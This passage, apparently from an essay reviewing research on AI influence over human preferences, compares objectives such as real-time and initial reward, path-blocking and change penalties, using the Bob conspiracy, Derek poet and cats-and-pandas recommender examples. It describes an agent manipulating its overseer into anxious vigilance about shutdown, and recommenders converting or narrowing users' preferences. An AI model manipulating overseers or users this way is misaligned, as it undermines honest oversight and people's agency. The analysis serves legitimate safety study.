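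The constraint requires the agent to keep the human vigilant but doesn't require honest means, and a human who asks for shutdown too often still counts as vigilant. Carey and Everitt concede that an agent meeting all three conditions might manipulate someone into being vigilant. For example, it could keep its overseer needlessly anxious, which an agent indifferent to the overseer's state of mind would have no reason to do.

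### Which of a person's preferences should count

All of these methods compare people with a baseline, and the right baseline has been hard to find. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* suggests that it may not exist. The paper models a person as having a set of possible states of mind, each with its own reward function, and the AI's actions can move the person between them. It calls a situation normatively ambiguous if no single policy is best by all of those reward functions.

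Its example is Bob, who may be his ordinary self or a conspiracy theorist. At each step the AI either shows him conspiracy material, which makes or keeps him a believer, or does nothing, which returns him to his ordinary self. The ordinary Bob rates seeing the material at −100, and the believer rates it at 100. For simplicity, doing nothing is worth 0 to both.

Real-time reward values each action by the preferences that the person has when it happens:

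$$\sum_t R_{\theta_t}(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}),$$

where $\theta_t$ is the person's state of mind at step $t$. The paper argues that recommenders trained for long-term clicks come closest to this. Initial reward values every action by the preferences the person began with, so it puts $\theta_0$ in place of $\theta_t$. That is close to a path-specific objective whose baseline stays fixed at the start.

| Score over five steps for always showing conspiracy material | Bob starts as his ordinary self | Bob starts as a believer |
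|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | 300 | 500 |
| Initial reward | −500 | 500 |

Doing nothing scores 0 throughout. Under real-time reward, the AI converts the ordinary Bob, because one step at −100 leads to four at 100. Initial reward prevents this, as an advocate of indifference would hope. But if Bob is already a believer when the system meets him, initial reward makes the AI keep him one. If he recovered by chance, it would convert him back against his wishes at the time. Asking Bob again later would not help, since a believer would say he wants more of the same. The paper calls this lock-in.

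The numbers give no reason to treat the ordinary Bob's preferences as the real ones. They also fit someone who dreads the first swimming lesson and comes to love swimming, and most people would want a good coach to get them past that first lesson. According to the paper, a different story with the same mathematical structure can make the influence look desirable. So designers cannot determine the right objective from the structure of the problem, even if they know exactly how a person's preferences would change.

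An objective that ignores changes in a person can also lead an agent to cause them. The paper adapts an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although it would not make him happy. Left alone, he never tries. Initial reward favours an assistant that talks him into it and keeps encouraging him, because his original self values the result. Once he is a poet he hates it, with a reward of −10 per step, but the assistant carries on because its score does not include the change in him. Reasonable people differ on whether the assistant has wronged Derek or given him what he most wanted, and I doubt that a better baseline would settle it.

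The paper compares eight objectives and finds that each either permits influence that people may not want or is too cautious. The cautious end is clearest in one of its own proposals, which accepts a policy $\pi$ only if it is unambiguously desirable, meaning that

$$\mathbb{E}U_{\theta}(\pi) \ge \mathbb{E}U_{\theta}(\pi_{\text{noop}}) \quad \text{for every } \theta,$$

where $\mathbb{E}U_{\theta}$ is the expected total reward by the preferences of state $\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ is the policy of doing nothing. Every version of the person must be at least as well off as if the system did not exist. This allows influence that all of them welcome. For Bob it allows only inaction, because the ordinary Bob and the believer disagree about everything else. The paper suggests that in such cases people should reconsider whether to build the system at all.

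### Leaving preferences alone or guarding them

Farquhar and colleagues argued for indifference on the grounds that nobody can specify which preferences people ought to have. The analysis of Bob and Derek strengthens their case. An agent that protects people has to act on some view of who they really are, and if that view is wrong, the agent gains by pushing them towards it. A wrong baseline also makes an indifferent agent's forecasts and recommendations worse, but that agent gains nothing from making people fit the baseline.

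Carroll and colleagues reply that giving preference changes a value of zero is also a judgement, and an implausible one. They describe their weighted sum as a way to hedge between several reasonable views of what a change is worth, giving each some weight. This seems right as far as it goes. A designer who refuses to rank preferences in effect favours a product that makes people surer of themselves in every quarrel over one that leaves them as they are, if the first gets slightly better ratings.

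Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew (2023) give a broader reason for protection in *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency*. They argue that building systems that do what people intend, the aim of much AI safety research, is not enough, because interacting with such systems also shapes what people intend, and people are poor at noticing this. They cite evidence from psychology and neuroscience that people's sense of control does not always match the control they have. A well-meant system could therefore steadily reduce people's options while they still feel free.

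Their remedy is to score people's agency separately from how well the system does what they want. The system would choose the action $a$ that maximises

$$E_{\text{AI}}\left(H_{\text{eval}}(a), I\right) + \sum_{i,j} w_i^j(a)\, f\!\left(g_{i,t+1}^{\,j}\right).$$

The first term is the AI's estimate of how a person with intention $I$ would rate the action. In the second, $f(g_{i,t+1}^{\,j})$ is the value of goal $i$ to person $j$ after the action, taking into account whether they can still achieve it. The weight $w$ is 1 unless the action lowers that value, in which case designers set it to penalise the loss. A large gain on one goal then cannot simply offset the loss of another.

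Mitelut and colleagues illustrate the danger with a simulated person who chooses 10,000 times among four options with the same average reward. When only random events changed how much the person valued each option, the person kept choosing all four. They then added an AI that recommended the option it expected the person to value most and raised that option's value by 1/200 the size of the random changes. Over time the person came to choose only one option. An AI that had only the person's starting values, which is close to an indifferent agent with a fixed baseline, slowed this narrowing but didn't prevent it. A hard limit on how far the AI could shift the value of any option preserved the choices, a result they call trivial.

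The simulation shows that repeated small pushes in the same direction can add up. It does not show that real assistants push like this, because the rule that a recommendation raises an option's value is an assumption, as it was in the simulated news recommender. The paper's proposal is also much harder to carry out than a path-specific objective, because the system would have to predict every affected person's future goals. The paper describes this as computationally demanding and suggests checking actions against basic human rights instead. But its central point doesn't depend on the simulation. If people cannot reliably notice that they are losing options, their approval is poor evidence that they are keeping them.

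### Blocking the path and penalising the change

Designers can combine the two approaches. They can calculate the agent's reward with the delicate state held at its baseline, so that manipulation adds no reward, and then subtract a separate penalty for the actual change in that state.

In Holtman's cats and pandas example, when the chance of a click on the first panda post is 0.51, a path-blocked recommender shows five panda posts because they are forecast to get 0.036 more clicks than five cat posts. As a side effect, 51 per cent of users become fond of pandas. Suppose the designers subtract $\lambda$ clicks for each user whose feelings about pandas change, compared with a default of showing cats. The panda posts then score $1.005 - 0.51\lambda$ and the cat posts score 0.969. The recommender shows cats if $\lambda$ is above about 0.07, so a penalty of a tenth of a click per changed user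 prevents the side effect that indifference alone permits.

The same penalty would be too small without blocking. An ordinary recommender expects 2.55 clicks from the panda posts, so it scores them $2.55 - 0.51\lambda$ and shows cats only if $\lambda$ is above 3.1. Blocking makes the penalty needed about 44 times smaller, because the penalty has to outweigh only the clicks the posts would get if people's preferences stayed as they are.

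| Chance of a click on the first panda post | Penalty needed to prevent the change, with blocking | Penalty needed without blocking |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | None | 2.58 |
| 0.51 | 0.07 | 3.10 |
| 0.60 | 0.69 | 3.39 |
| 0.70 | 1.39 | 3.62 |

The figures are in clicks per changed user. They suggest a reason to combine the methods, even for designers who mainly want to keep penalties small. Carroll and colleagues kept ordinary engagement as one of the three terms in their objective, so their penalty has to offset all the engagement gained by changing users. Replacing that term with a path-specific score would be a natural next experiment.

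But a small penalty is only enough if the measurement is accurate. Suppose the company finds out who has become fond of pandas with a questionnaire that misclassifies one user in five. The measured difference between showing pandas and showing cats is then only 60 per cent of the true one, and the penalty needed at 0.51 rises from 0.07 to 0.12, so a tenth of a click is no longer enough. With blocking alone, the company would not need to measure users' real feelings, only to model what they would have been.

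The penalty also brings back the instrumental control incentive that blocking had removed. There is again a directed path from the recommender's choice through the user's opinions to its score, so the recommender has an incentive to keep those opinions where the default would have left them. Suppose a friend's enthusiasm is about to make someone fond of pandas, and the designers' model of the default doesn't include the friend. The recommender then gains by putting the person off pandas. A smaller penalty weakens this incentive, which is another advantage of needing only a small one.

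A penalty of a tenth of a click would still leave the pandas at 0.60, enough for the recommender to show them. To prevent that change in preferences, designers would have to raise the penalty to about 0.7. The recommender would then also withhold posts that taught people something or got them interested in a sport, if those posts were no more appealing at first than the pandas. The calculation is the same for pandas, crash diets and swimming lessons, so someone has to decide which of these changes the penalty should cover.
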